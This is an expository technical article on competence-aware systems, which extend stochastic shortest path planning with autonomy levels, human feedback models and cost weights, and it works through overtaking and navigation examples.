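# Stochastic shortest path models of competence-aware systems with discrete autonomy levels

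## Shortest paths under uncertainty and levels of autonomy

A competence-aware system (CAS) is a robot or vehicle whose planner chooses, at every step, both an action and how much human involvement to use in carrying it out. A delivery robot might cross an empty lobby alone, cross a busy road while someone watches, and call a person to open a door it cannot open itself. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and their partners introduced the idea in 2020 by extending the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), a planning problem in which actions have uncertain outcomes and the aim is to reach a goal at the least expected total cost. They added levels of autonomy, a model of how the human will respond, and a cost for the human's effort.

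### The stochastic shortest path problem

To solve an ordinary shortest path problem, a planner finds the cheapest route through a map on which every road leads where it should. In the stochastic version the planner picks an action and chance picks where it leads. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, write an SSP as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, C, s_0, G \rangle$, where:

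- $S$ is a finite set of states, the situations the system can be in;
- $A$ is a finite set of actions;
- $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $C(s, a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, a positive number;
- $s_0$ is the state in which the system starts;
- $G$ is the set of goal states.

The system must stop incurring costs once it reaches the goal. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, uses a single goal state and explicitly specifies that every action taken there leaves the system at the goal and costs nothing.

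A solution is a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns an action to every state. It differs from a route in that it covers the places where the system might end up by bad luck as well as those it hopes to visit. Each policy has an expected cost to the goal from each state, $V^\pi(s)$, which satisfies

$$V^\pi(s) = C(s, \pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\, V^\pi(s').$$

In words, the expected cost from here is the cost of the next action plus the average cost from wherever that action leads, weighted by probability. An optimal policy makes this cost as small as possible, and the optimal costs $V^*$ satisfy the Bellman equation:

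$$V^*(s) = \min_{a} \Big[ C(s, a) + \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave the problem its standard analysis in 1991. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) restates their result that, under mild conditions, a policy is optimal if and only if it meets the Bellman criterion. A planner can therefore look for the best policy one state at a time, without listing every possible path.

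A robot in front of a door that sticks can push the door or take a detour. Each push costs 1 and opens the door with probability 0.5, and a failed push leaves the robot where it started. The detour costs 3 and always works. If $v$ is the expected cost of pushing until the door opens, then $v = 1 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times v$, which gives $v = 2$, so pushing is better than the detour. With a success probability of $p$, the expected cost of pushing is $1/p$, so the detour is better when $p$ is below one third.

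An SSP is a kind of Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robot that has already failed four times therefore still faces an expected cost of 2, because the state "in front of the door" does not record the failures. If repeated failure is a sign that someone has locked the door, the modeller has to include the number of failures in the state.

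A policy is *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and *improper* otherwise. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) takes this definition from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. The chance that the sticky door is still shut after $n$ pushes is $0.5^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so pushing it is proper even though no fixed number of pushes guarantees success. Pushing a locked door is improper because the door never opens.

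*Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) gives the usual two conditions under which an optimal policy exists and is proper. At least one proper policy must exist, and every improper policy must have an infinite expected cost from at least one state. Without the second condition, pushes could have zero cost. The robot could then push a locked door forever at a total cost of 0, which is less than 3, and the lowest-cost plan would never reach the goal. If every step has a positive cost, a policy that may never reach the goal has an infinite expected cost.

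So far the robot has acted alone. Suppose it can also ask a passer-by, who always gets the door open. The robot should ask if the designer's penalty for using the passer-by's time is below 2, and keep pushing if it is above 2.

### Scales of autonomy

For a long time, designers of automated systems assigned a task either to the human or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (*Ergonomics*, 1999) describes that tradition and the argument for intermediate levels, which is that operators who stay involved understand the situation better and perform better when they have to step in.

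*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) credits the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors with the first levels of autonomy and traces later versions of the idea. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles, with their sensors and mechanical arms, at different degrees of automation. Raja Parasuraman and co-authors used a scale from 1, where the human makes every decision, to 10, where the computer does. They applied it separately to acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a system could rank high at gathering data and low at acting on it. A NASA group later built a tool for finding the level that best balances cost, safety and efficiency in the functions of a spacecraft's flight management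 system.

For cars the familiar scale is that of the engineering body SAE International. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014, has six levels:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation |
| 1 | Driver assistance |
| 2 | Partial driving automation |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation |
| 4 | High driving automation |
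| 5 | Full driving automation |

Basich and colleagues mention five levels in their 2020 paper, perhaps leaving out Level 0. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues place General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3 the driver must be ready to take over if necessary.

Under the standard, a level describes the feature in use at a given moment, although people often speak of "a Level 2 car". The same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 a few minutes later. The level also depends on the role that the design gives the driver, whatever the driver is doing. Someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A planner also needs a rule for choosing between features from one stretch of road to the next, which the taxonomy does not provide.

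### Adjustable autonomy and semi-autonomous systems

Researchers on *adjustable autonomy* had been working on such rules since the 1990s. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) uses the term for agents that vary their own autonomy as they work, typically by handing decisions to a person. The person often decides better, but interruptions are disruptive and the person may not answer. Earlier systems variously handed over decisions when a human decision had higher expected utility, when uncertainty was high, when there was a risk of serious harm, or when the agent lacked the necessary ability.

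Scerri and colleagues learned the limits of such rules from Electric Elves, a system that ran for more than six months at the University of Southern California. Each member of a research group had a software assistant that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and helped to find speakers. The first version learned from its user's past answers when to decide and when to ask. If the user did not reply, the assistant kept waiting, which left colleagues waiting in the meeting room. The developers then made the assistant decide alone after five minutes without a reply. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director after over-generalising from its training examples, and a third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

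The 50 delays are the most instructive of these failures for anyone who builds planners. Each delay caused little inconvenience and followed correctly from a learned rule, but only an agent that looks ahead over a whole sequence of actions can see that one longer delay would have inconvenienced everybody less. Scerri and colleagues therefore replaced the learned rules with an MDP that weighed the risk of a wrong decision, the harm from keeping the team waiting and the disruption from changing its arrangements. In their experiments the agent made more decisions alone as the penalty for handing them over rose, as one would hope. They also let users forbid or require particular actions. The deployment was small and all three authors were among its users, but the failures are plain enough to be convincing without a large sample.

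Shlomo Zilberstein, who leads the Massachusetts group, set out the wider problem a few years before competence-aware systems appeared. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate autonomously under some conditions but may need human intervention to achieve its goals. By this definition many "autonomous" products are semi-autonomous. He sorts them by what their planners know:

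- A *type I* system plans as if it were the only actor. A Roomba vacuum cleaner may get a lift to the next floor from its owner, but it cannot plan on one.
- A *type II* system has a model of what people may do and uses it in its plans. For the Roomba this might amount to texting the owner and waiting.

Zilberstein also separates *live states* from *dead ends*. In a dead end, the goal is out of reach even with human help, as when a Mars rover has drained its battery and can no longer charge it. He calls a type II system *strong* if it always keeps itself in a safe state, given some model of human behaviour that should allow for delay and error. This guarantee depends on the quality of that model, and he acknowledges that general ways of representing human actions did not yet exist. He found earlier work on reducing how often a robot bothers people and on how long they can safely neglect it,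 but no methods that plan a whole task to minimise the burden on the human while respecting the limits on handing over control.

Zilberstein's group first studied how a car and its driver pass control back and forth. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, by Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, presents a formal model of this, and The Recorder (2016), a local newspaper, reported tests in a driving simulator.

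### Why one level per mission is not enough

A planner that can hand over control safely must still decide where to do so and how much help to request. According to Basich and colleagues, much of the earlier work on variable autonomy used only two levels, none and full. They also discuss a method by Marc Rigter and co-authors that selects either a human operator or one of several automatic controllers for the whole episode.

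In an invented example, a robot has to travel through nine empty corridors and one busy crossing. Supervision takes one unit of a person's time per stretch and prevents all accidents. Without supervision, the corridors are safe, but the crossing carries a 0.2 chance of an accident as bad as losing 50 units, which is an expected loss of 10. The expected total loss is therefore 10 units whether a person supervises the whole mission or none of it, but 1 unit if the planner asks for supervision only at the crossing.

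Basich and colleagues doubt that engineers can choose the right autonomy level in advance for every situation in an open environment. A maker might clear a car to drive itself only on highways, by day and in good weather, and so require the driver's attention needlessly on many other roads that the car could manage. Testing can also make a system look more capable than it is. In *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, Basich (2020) expects the first policy of a newly deployed system to rely on the human too much in some places and too little in others, with the waste and the risk of failure growing until something corrects it.

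Some reasons for caution may also be things the machine cannot perceive. For example, a person might stop a robot on a winter pavement because of black ice that its sensors cannot detect. Basich and colleagues therefore want a system that learns the limits on its autonomy from human responses and respects them without knowing the reasons for them.

### Who built the formulation, and when

Six people wrote the first paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2020. Connor Basich, Justin Svegliato and Zilberstein were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Joydeep Biswas was at the University of Texas at Austin. Kyle Wray and Stefan Witwicki worked at the Alliance Innovation Lab in Silicon Valley, which belongs to Nissan and its partners. Wray had worked on the handover model as one of Zilberstein's graduate students. The link to Nissan explains why the running example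 is a car with a driver, and the team had tried an early version on a prototype vehicle by the time of the conference.

At the same conference, Basich presented a two-page plan for his doctorate. He wanted to detect features missing from a system's model of the world by looking for human feedback that seems random, to reuse old feedback after engineers modify the system, and to handle fleets in which different people give feedback by different standards.

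Basich and colleagues carry out the first item on that list in the long journal paper, which has a preprint dated 2022 and was published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They restate the model in more general terms and add *iterative state space refinement*, which splits states more finely where the human's responses do not fit the existing description. Svegliato had by then moved to the University of California, Berkeley.

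Basich completed his dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, in May 2023. It begins with the basic model, and each later chapter relaxes one or more of that model's assumptions. One chapter allows for several human operators who differ and whose condition changes over time. Saaduddin Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein also presented this extension at AAMAS that year. Another chapter deals with people who respond to what they expect the system to do next.

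## How levels of autonomy and human feedback enter the planning problem

A competence-aware system plans with three models. The *domain model* is the ordinary SSP of the task. The *autonomy model* defines the ways the system may carry out each action, and the *feedback model* predicts how the human will respond.

Basich and colleagues explain these models with a self-driving car that has stopped behind a parked truck. To get past, the car has to use the oncoming lane, but the truck blocks its view of oncoming traffic. The car can stop and wait, edge out for a better view, or go. The domain model includes these actions, their costs and the states they may lead to, but it leaves out the driver, who might take the wheel, forbid the manoeuvre or just watch.

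### The autonomy model

The autonomy model is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{L}, \kappa, \mu \rangle$. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, restate the original definition a few months after the first paper:

- $\mathcal{L}$ is a finite set of levels of autonomy;
- $\kappa(s, a)$, the autonomy profile, is the set of levels permitted for action $a$ in state $s$;
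- $\mu(s, l, a, l')$, the cost of autonomy, is the system's own cost of carrying out $a$ at level $l'$ in state $s$, when it used level $l$ for the action before.

Each level is a set of constraints on the system, usually paired with a form of human involvement that makes up for them. The standard example has four:

| Level | Name | How the system carries out the action | Possible signals (2020) |
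|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$ | No autonomy | The human does it | None |
| $l_1$ | Verified autonomy | The system does it if the human approves beforehand | Approval, disapproval |
| $l_2$ | Supervised autonomy | The system does it while the human watches | No feedback, override |
| $l_3$ | Unsupervised autonomy | The system does it alone | None |

The autonomy profile $\kappa$ is a hard constraint. If the law forbids autonomous driving in a school zone, $\kappa$ contains only $l_0$ there, and the planner cannot pick another level however much that would reduce the cost. The cost of autonomy covers things like the time a car spends waiting for a remote operator to become free, or the extra energy its sensors use at a higher setting.

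These four levels go back at least to October 2019, when Nissan, Renault and the University of Massachusetts filed a patent application. The published application, *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making* (Basich, Wray and colleagues, 2021), lists them under the same names. The general definition, however, lets a designer use any finite set of levels. For a simulation in which the car makes a new decision every second or so, Basich and colleagues dropped verified autonomy because asking the driver to approve every action could be impractical or even dangerous.

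### The feedback model

The feedback model is a tuple $\langle \Sigma, \lambda, \rho, \tau \rangle$, where:

- $\Sigma$ is a finite set of signals that the system can receive from the human;
- $\lambda(\sigma \mid s, l, a, l')$, the feedback profile, is the probability of signal $\sigma$ when the system attempts action $a$ at level $l'$ in state $s$, having just used level $l$;
- $\rho(s, l, a, l')$ is the human cost of that step;
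- $\tau(s, a, s')$, the human transition function, is the probability that the system ends up in state $s'$ if the human takes control when it attempts $a$ in $s$.

The standard example has four signals: approval ($\oplus$), disapproval ($\ominus$), override ($\oslash$) and no feedback ($\emptyset$). No feedback is included because it is informative under supervision, when the driver could have intervened but did not.

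Some earlier researchers trained robots with numerical rewards from people, or with full demonstrations of a task. Basich and colleagues instead use a few discrete signals, which are easy for a person to give and for the system to interpret. A driver approves by saying "yes" or pressing a button on a touchscreen, and overrides by braking, accelerating or steering while the car is in control. The signals do not record intensity, so an override by a mildly impatient driver looks the same in the data as one by a terrified driver. Basich and colleagues leave the severity of feedback to future work.

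The human transition function $\tau$ describes only where the system ends up once a person is in control. The planner uses it to predict the result of a takeover, not to learn how to drive. The human does not have to finish what the system started. A driver who takes over as the car edges out may well decide to stay behind the truck, so $\tau$ assigns that outcome some probability.

At deployment nobody knows the true $\lambda$ and $\tau$, so the planner uses estimates and updates them from experience. If the designers knew both exactly, they would only have to solve a straightforward planning problem. To keep the model clear, Basich and colleagues leave out the handover, which can take time and go wrong.

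### States and actions that carry a level

A CAS combines the three models into one larger SSP, $\langle \bar S, \bar A, \bar T, \bar C, \bar s_0, \bar G \rangle$. The bars distinguish its parts from those of the domain model:

- $\bar S = S \times \mathcal{L}$, so a state is a domain state together with the level that the system used for its last action;
- $\bar A = A \times \mathcal{L}$, so an action is a domain action together with the level at which to carry it out;
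- $\bar T$ gives the transition probabilities, which combine $T$, $\lambda$ and $\tau$;
- $\bar C$ gives the costs, which combine $C$, $\mu$ and $\rho$;
- $\bar s_0$ is the initial domain state paired with some level;
- $\bar G$ is the set of goal states.

The state includes the level at which the system has just acted, and the planner chooses the level of the next action. A car that has driven up to the truck unsupervised is in the state (behind the truck, $l_3$). If its policy there is (go, $l_2$), it starts to overtake with the driver watching. If it gets past, its new state is (past the truck, $l_2$). With three domain actions and four levels, the planner has up to 12 choices in each state and four times as many states as the domain model.

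Designers accept this drawback because the state has to include anything that affects the driver's response, just as it had to include the failed pushes at the sticky door. Basich and colleagues suggest that a driver who has been supervising may be less likely to override than one who has not, because the supervising driver has a better idea of what the car is doing. The planner can account for this difference only if the state includes the last autonomy level.

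Storing the previous level also lets designers add a small cost for each change of level. This discourages plans that make a driver take over and let go every few seconds, which soon becomes exhausting. But because the state includes only the last level, it doesn't distinguish a driver worn out by an hour of interruptions from one who has just had the first, unless the designer adds fatigue to the state.

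A policy for a CAS assigns a pair $(a, l')$ to every pair $(s, l)$, and it may use only levels that $\kappa$ permits. With the costs combined into a single number, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(s,l) = \min_{a,\; l' \in \kappa(s,a)} \Big[ \bar C\big((s,l),(a,l')\big) + \sum_{s'} \bar T\big((s,l),(a,l'),s'\big)\, V^*(s',l') \Big].$$

The level in the next state is always $l'$, the one just used, so only the domain state $s'$ is random. The minimum runs over actions and levels together, so the planner can choose a longer road if it is likely to need less help there. In the patent application, Basich and colleagues contrast this with adjusting the level of autonomy while a plan is under way, when it may be too late to take the other road.

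### The transition function at the four levels

The transition function is where the human's behaviour affects the plan. In the 2020 version, as Basich and colleagues give it, the probability of reaching domain state $s'$ depends on the chosen level $l'$ as follows:

- at $l_0$ (no autonomy), $\bar T = \tau(s,a,s')$;
- at $l_1$ (verified), $\bar T = \lambda(\oplus)\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\ominus)\,[s = s']$;
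- at $l_2$ (supervised), $\bar T = \lambda(\oslash)\,\tau(s,a,s') + \lambda(\emptyset)\,T(s,a,s')$;
- at $l_3$ (unsupervised), $\bar T = T(s,a,s')$.

Here $\lambda(\oplus)$ is short for the probability of approval given the current state, the last level, the action and the chosen level. The same shorthand applies to the other signals. The bracket $[s = s']$ equals 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise.

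When the robot has no autonomy, the human carries out the action, so the outcome depends on the human transition function, not on the robot's chance of success.

Under verified autonomy, the human always answers the robot's request for approval. If the human approves, the action has the same outcome probabilities as if the robot had acted alone. If the human disapproves, the robot stays where it is, but the request still uses up a step and the stored level becomes $l_1$, so the chance of approval may be different the next time the robot asks.

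Under supervised autonomy, the robot begins the action, and its transition probabilities apply unless the human overrides it, in which case the human's apply. Unsupervised autonomy uses the transition function from the domain model.

The notation in two of the original papers can confuse readers. The journal paper uses $l$ for the stored level and also writes the conditions as $l = l_0$ and so on, although its explanation makes clear that the cases depend on the level at which the system is about to act. The July 2020 paper numbers the levels 1 to 4 in its prose but $l_0$ to $l_3$ in its formulas, so its "Level 3" is $l_2$, supervised autonomy.

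### One overtaking manoeuvre at all four levels

Suppose that the car succeeds in overtaking with probability 0.5 and is otherwise still behind the truck. The driver approves the manoeuvre with probability 0.6 when asked, overrides it with probability 0.3 when supervising, and always gets past when in control. The 2020 equations then give these chances of getting past in one step:

| Level | Calculation | Chance of advancing |
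|---|---|---|
| $l_0$, no autonomy | $1$ | 1 |
| $l_1$, verified | $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0$ | 0.30 |
| $l_2$, supervised | $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1$ | 0.65 |
| $l_3$, unsupervised | $0.5$ | 0.5 |

Verified autonomy does worst here, although it involves the driver more than unsupervised autonomy does. The driver's approval lets the car try but doesn't help it succeed, so the chance of advancing can't exceed the car's own 0.5. On average, the car needs about 3.3 steps to get past at $l_1$, 2 at $l_3$ and 1.5 at $l_2$. If only speed mattered, the planner would hand over to the driver at $l_0$. Other levels can be better only because the driver's effort has a cost.

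Supervision helps because the driver is better at overtaking than the car. If the car succeeds with probability $p$ and the driver overrides with probability $o$, supervision adds $o(1-p)$ to the chance of success. Basich and colleagues set $p$ to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in their navigation simulation, depending on the number of lanes. With an override probability of 0.3, supervision would add 0.24, 0.15 or 0.06, so it helps most where the car is least likely to succeed. Supervision would lower the chance of success if the driver were worse at overtaking than the car.

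A nervous driver who often overrides the system makes supervised autonomy look more effective in the transition function. The drawback appears only in the cost function, which can penalize each override.

The planner has to rely on its estimate of $\lambda$, which may be very inaccurate at first. The same simulation initially gave every possible signal an equal probability. The overtaking car would then start with an estimated chance of advancing of 0.25 when asking permission ($l_1$), below the true value of 0.30, and 0.75 under supervision ($l_2$), above the true value of 0.65.

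The stored level can matter just as much. If a driver overrides with probability 0.1 after supervising and 0.3 otherwise, the chance of advancing at $l_2$ is 0.55 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. The planner may therefore choose differently even though the car is in the same place and attempts the same manoeuvre.

Suppose that a failed attempt ends in a collision. Asking permission does not make the car safer if it keeps asking until the driver agrees, because it still gets past the truck half the time and collides the other half, as it would without asking. The chance of a collision in one step is lower at $l_1$ than at $l_3$ (0.30 compared with 0.5), but only because the driver often says no and the car waits.

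A sensible driver would approve the action when the road is clear and refuse when it is not. The equation multiplies the chance of approval by the chance of success, which treats the two as independent given the state and action. It captures the driver's good judgement only if the state includes whether the road is clear, because the planner can then learn that approval and success are both more likely when it is.

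### What changed between 2020 and 2023

The 2023 journal version keeps the same overall structure but changes several of its parts:

| | 2020 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Fully ordered | Partially ordered |
| Autonomy profile | $\kappa(s, a)$ | $\kappa(s, l, a)$, which includes the last level |
| Approved action at $l_1$ | The robot acts as if alone | The robot acts under supervision |
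| Override at $l_3$ | Impossible | Possible |
| Costs | One aggregated cost | A vector of three costs |

Two of these changes affect the transition function. At $l_1$ it becomes

$$\bar T = \lambda(\oplus)\,\bar T\big(\bar s,(a,l_2),s'\big) + \lambda(\ominus)\,[s = s'],$$

and the line that applied only to $l_2$ now covers $l_3$ as well:

$$\bar T = \lambda(\oslash)\,\tau(s,a,s') + \lambda(\emptyset)\,T(s,a,s').$$

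At $l_1$, a driver who has approved the manoeuvre now also watches it and can still step in. The chance of advancing rises from 0.30 to $0.6 \times 0.65 = 0.39$. Having the driver keep watching is closer to how people behave, since someone who has just agreed to a risky manoeuvre is unlikely to look away. The idea predates 2023, since one claim in the patent application by Basich and colleagues already describes a car that receives approval, acts while a human monitors it, and switches to manual control if the human overrides.

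The $l_1$ line uses the ordinary override probability for supervised autonomy, conditioned on the level used before the request. The driver's approval does not reduce this probability, although one would expect a driver who has just approved a manoeuvre to interrupt it less often.

At $l_3$, the journal version allows for the possibility that someone in the car takes the wheel, although the level does not require anyone to be in the car. If that happens with probability 0.1, the overtaking car's chance of advancing rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Basich and colleagues expect such overrides to be rarer than under supervision, and they set the probability to zero in their navigation simulation, which reproduces the 2020 result.

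The change from a full to a partial order allows some pairs of levels to be unranked relative to each other. The journal paper compares two levels by fixing each in turn for a whole task and finding the best policy's expected cost. One level ranks at or below another only if its expected cost is no higher on every task.

The overtaking car shows that this comparison may not rank the levels. Suppose each attempt costs 1, nothing else has a cost, and the 2023 equations apply with no overrides at $l_3$. On a road where the car succeeds with probability 0.2, the average cost of getting past is about 3.8 with verified autonomy and 5 with unsupervised autonomy. On a road where it succeeds with probability 0.5, the average costs are about 2.6 and 2. Neither level has the lower cost on both roads, so neither ranks above the other.

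The definition ranks levels by cost, with lower-cost levels ranked lower, so the four levels come out in their usual order only if expected cost rises with autonomy. But Basich and colleagues expect the cost of human involvement to fall as autonomy rises, which would tend to reverse the order. The inequality would make more sense if it compared rewards. The order is still useful in practice because a system that seeks permission for new levels moves to adjacent ones.

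Including the previous level in $\kappa$ lets designers restrict changes of level as well as the levels themselves. For example, they could prevent a car at high speed from switching directly from unsupervised driving to no autonomy ($l_0$), so that a driver who has not been watching first spends some time supervising. In the 2020 version, designers could discourage this switch with a high cost, but they could not use $\kappa$ to forbid it without also forbidding $l_0$ to a driver who was already paying attention.

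The 2020 version applies a function $g$ to the task cost, the cost of autonomy and the human cost, and the planner uses the result. The journal version keeps the three costs as a vector, $[C \;\; \mu \;\; \rho]^{\mathsf T}$. If a designer takes a weighted sum of them, as the paper suggests, the two versions are equivalent. The vector also allows other approaches, such as ranking the costs by importance or capping one of them, but Basich and colleagues warn that the properties they derive for a single combined cost may not hold in those cases.

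The definition of the goal also changed. In 2020 the goal was a single domain state paired with some level, so, taken literally, a car that reached its destination at any other level would not have finished its journey. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, for a 2021 robotics conference) uses a set of goal states, and the journal version points out that this set can include the destination at every level.

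Of the three versions, only the 2021 paper lets $\tau$ depend on the previous level and the chosen one. Its model can therefore represent a driver who takes over more skilfully after watching the road than after reading. The journal version goes back to a $\tau$ that depends only on the domain state and the action. There, a driver who has been reading may be more likely to override, but once in control drives just as well as one who has been watching the road.

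*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) adopts partially ordered levels but keeps $\kappa(s, a)$ and the 2020 transition equations, with a factor added to those equations for changes in the operator's condition. Its general definition also gives each level its own transition function, which would suit a robot that drives better with its sensors at a higher setting. With the operator's condition held fixed, the overtaking car's chance of advancing under verified autonomy is 0.30 in this paper and 0.39 in the journal paper of the same year.

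## How task cost is traded against human burden

At every step a competence-aware system incurs a task cost $C$, a cost of autonomy $\mu$ and a human cost $\rho$. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each cost before a planner can choose between a quick plan that needs a lot of help and a slow plan that needs none.

### What each cost measures

The task cost $C(s,a)$ depends only on the state and the action, so a left turn has the same task cost whether the car or the driver makes it. The cost of autonomy $\mu$ is added to the task cost and represents the cost to the system itself of using a particular autonomy level.

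The human cost $\rho$ represents the burden on the person who helps the system. Basich and colleagues expect this to be mainly an opportunity cost, the value of what the person could otherwise be doing, but they also include stress and exertion. Watching a car turn left takes as long as turning left by hand but is less work, so a designer can give them different human costs.

A designer can easily count the same loss twice. When a car waits for an operator, the car's lost time belongs in $\mu$ and the operator's time in $\rho$. A passenger in the car also loses time, and the designer must count that loss in either $\mu$ or $\rho$, but not both.

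The cost per minute of human help can also vary. In Mahmud and colleagues' simulated fleet of delivery vehicles, a local operator can help only one vehicle at a time, so they scale the human cost with the fleet's current demand. They assume that there are enough remote operators, who can offer only limited help, so they add no opportunity cost for using them. Every request to transfer control still has a small fixed cost.

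In the 2020 version of the model, $\mu$ could be any real number, so a designer could reward the system for using a level. The journal version rules out negative costs, and therefore loops that reward the system for repeating them.

### Weights as exchange rates

Basich and colleagues proposed a weighted sum in 2020 as the simplest way to combine the costs:

$$\bar C = w_C\, C + w_\mu\, \mu + w_\rho\, \rho.$$

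Only the ratios between the three weights matter, because doubling them all doubles the cost of every plan and leaves the best plan unchanged. If a designer sets $w_C = w_\mu = 1$ and writes $w$ for the weight on human cost, then $w$ is the most robot effort the designer would accept to save one unit of human effort. If both are measured in minutes and $w = 3$, the robot should take a two-minute detour to save someone a minute, but not a four-minute detour.

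The weighted sum is popular partly because it leaves the mathematics alone. The expected total of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected totals,

$$V^\pi = w_C V^\pi_C + w_\mu V^\pi_\mu + w_\rho V^\pi_\rho,$$

so the planner can combine the costs at each step and solve the ordinary Bellman equation. A cost that rises more steeply the more a person has already done would break this equality, because the price of the next step would depend on the earlier ones.

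In a simulated drone surveillance task, Mahmud and colleagues ran a rival planner twice, once ignoring human cost and once including it. The first plan earned about 286 units of task reward and incurred 178 units of human cost, while the second earned 228 and incurred 52. The second plan therefore gave up 58 units of reward to save 126 units of human cost, which is worthwhile if avoiding a unit of human cost is worth more than about 0.46 units of reward. The published totals weight the two equally, so the second plan scores much higher.

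The designer chooses how to weight task cost against human burden, and the system does not correct that choice through experience. A competence-aware system learns how likely people are to approve or override its actions, but it takes the costs as given, so a driver who finds supervision exhausting has no signal for telling it so. A fleet's owner, its operator and a passenger might also each choose a different weight.

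Even a designer who knows everyone's preferences may struggle to turn them into weights. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) point out in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* that a problem with several objectives usually has many reasonable solutions, each better than the others in some respect, and that these are hard to lay out and compare. In practice, a designer would probably try a few weights, look at the resulting plans and adjust the weights.

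### The prices in the navigation simulation

For their 2023 navigation simulation, Basich and colleagues put a car on a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. At an intersection the car can go straight, turn left or right, or make a U-turn. Each manoeuvre has a task cost of 10 and always succeeds. The other prices depend on the level:

| Level | Task cost | Human cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$, no autonomy | 10 | 10 | None |
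| $l_1$, verified | 10 | 2 | 3 if the driver refuses |
| $l_2$, supervised | 10 | 1 | 10 if the driver overrides |
| $l_3$, unsupervised | 10 | 0 | None |

The formal definitions of $\mu$ and $\rho$ do not include the human's response, so the planner has to weight each penalty by its probability. The estimated cost of a level therefore changes as the system learns about its driver.

Let $o$ be the probability that the driver overrides a supervised manoeuvre. After an override the driver completes the manoeuvre, so the car ends up in the same place at every level. With equal weights, the costs are:

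- $20$ at $l_0$;
- $11 + 10o$ at $l_2$;
- $10$ at $l_3$.

Supervision has a lower cost than handing control to the driver when $11 + 10o < 20$, or $o < 0.9$. Handing over from the start therefore makes sense only if the driver would interrupt more than nine in ten manoeuvres.

Verified autonomy needs an assumption about what happens after a refusal. Suppose the car asks once and hands over if the driver says no, which happens with probability $r$. The request costs 12. A refusal adds the penalty of 3 and then the 20 for handing over, so the expected cost is

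$$12 + 23r,$$

which is below 20 if $r < 8/23$, or about 0.35. This figure charges the task cost of 10 twice when the driver refuses, although the car has not moved in the meantime. That follows from the definition of $C$, which depends on the state and the attempted action and takes no account of the answer. A designer who waived the charge for refused requests would get $12 + 13r$ and a break-even point of about 0.62.

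Asking permission looks even worse beside supervision. In the journal version the driver can still override a manoeuvre after approving it. If such an override is as likely as usual and also costs 10, asking first costs $12 + 23r + 10(1-r)o$. That exceeds the cost of supervision by

$$1 + r(23 - 10o),$$

which is positive for every possible $r$ and $o$. At these prices the car should never ask permission for a manoeuvre if it could do it under supervision.

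The weight on human cost moves the break-even points, as a recalculation with three different weights shows:

| Weight $w$ on human cost | Cost at $l_0$ | Cost at $l_2$ | Supervision is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | $10.5 + 10o$ | $o < 0.45$ |
| 1 | 20 | $11 + 10o$ | $o < 0.9$ |
| 2 | 30 | $12 + 10o$ | Always |

In the table, the override penalty is a cost to the system, as Basich and colleagues describe it, so the weight does not affect it. If the designer treated it as a cost to the driver, the weight would multiply it too, and the break-even point would stay at 0.9 whatever the weight. How the designer classifies a penalty can therefore matter as much as the choice of weight.

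Overtaking has different break-even points because it can fail. Each attempt has a task cost of 1 and succeeds with probability $p$, which is again 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Handing over costs 11, assuming that the driver always gets past. A car that keeps trying under supervision pays $2 + 10o$ per attempt and gets past with probability $o + (1-o)p$, so its expected cost is

$$\frac{2 + 10o}{o + (1-o)p}.$$

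This is below 11 if $o$ is under about 0.17, 0.78 or 0.87 for the three values of $p$, respectively. When the car usually fails, the driver has to sit through many attempts, so even an occasional override makes it better to hand over at once.

### Why the middle levels never win

At an intersection, unsupervised autonomy costs 10 for every manoeuvre, whatever the driver would have done, while every other level costs at least 11. It also has the lowest cost for overtaking, where repeating the attempt unsupervised until it succeeds costs 5, 2 or 1.25 on average.

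No manoeuvre in this simulation can end in an accident, so supervision has none to prevent. At a right turn with a blocked view and a pedestrian and another vehicle nearby, the simulated driver always wants to take over, apart from some random error, but letting the car make the turn alone still has the lower cost.

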